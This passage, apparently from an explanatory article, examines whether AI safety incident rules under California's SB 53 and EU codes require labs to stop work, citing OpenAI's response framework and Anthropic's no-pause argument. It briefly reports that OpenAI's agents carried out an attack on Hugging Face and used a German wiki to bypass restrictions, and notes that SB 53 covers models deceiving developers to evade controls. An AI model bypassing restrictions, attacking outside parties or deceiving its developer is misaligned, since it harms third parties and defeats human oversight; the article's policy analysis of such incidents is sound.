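The law mostly covers reporting incidents, not stopping work. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to comply with California's SB 53 and the EU's code of practice, describes a response plan for safety incidents. Staff assess an incident's severity, notify the right teams, investigate the cause and, "if necessary, take action to mitigate and contain" it. They then decide whether they must report it to the authorities. The framework sets no time limit for containment and does not require a pause.

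Under SB 53, developers must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The law does not require them to stop the model.

It is also unclear whether the Hugging Face attack would count. SB 53's definition includes a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe, except in a test designed to elicit that behaviour. OpenAI's agents were being tested on hacking, not on deceiving OpenAI, so lawyers could argue either side. In Europe, the reporting rules may not cover the model that carried out most of the attack, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*.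 OpenAI had never intended to release that model.

Some escapes may fall outside any reporting rule. According to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions*, OpenAI has said that the industry has no clear standard for reporting unexpected behaviour that isn't a conventional security breach, and was preparing its own disclosure framework.

SB 53 also requires other large developers to describe how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents. It is unclear whether Anthropic or Google DeepMind gives its staff a deadline like OpenAI's. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that in August, Anthropic cited a 186-page risk report in arguing that it did not need to pause its most capable models as long as its safeguards held. On that reasoning, work continues until a safeguard fails, so the public's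 protection depends on how quickly Anthropic notices the failure and who then has to stop the work.
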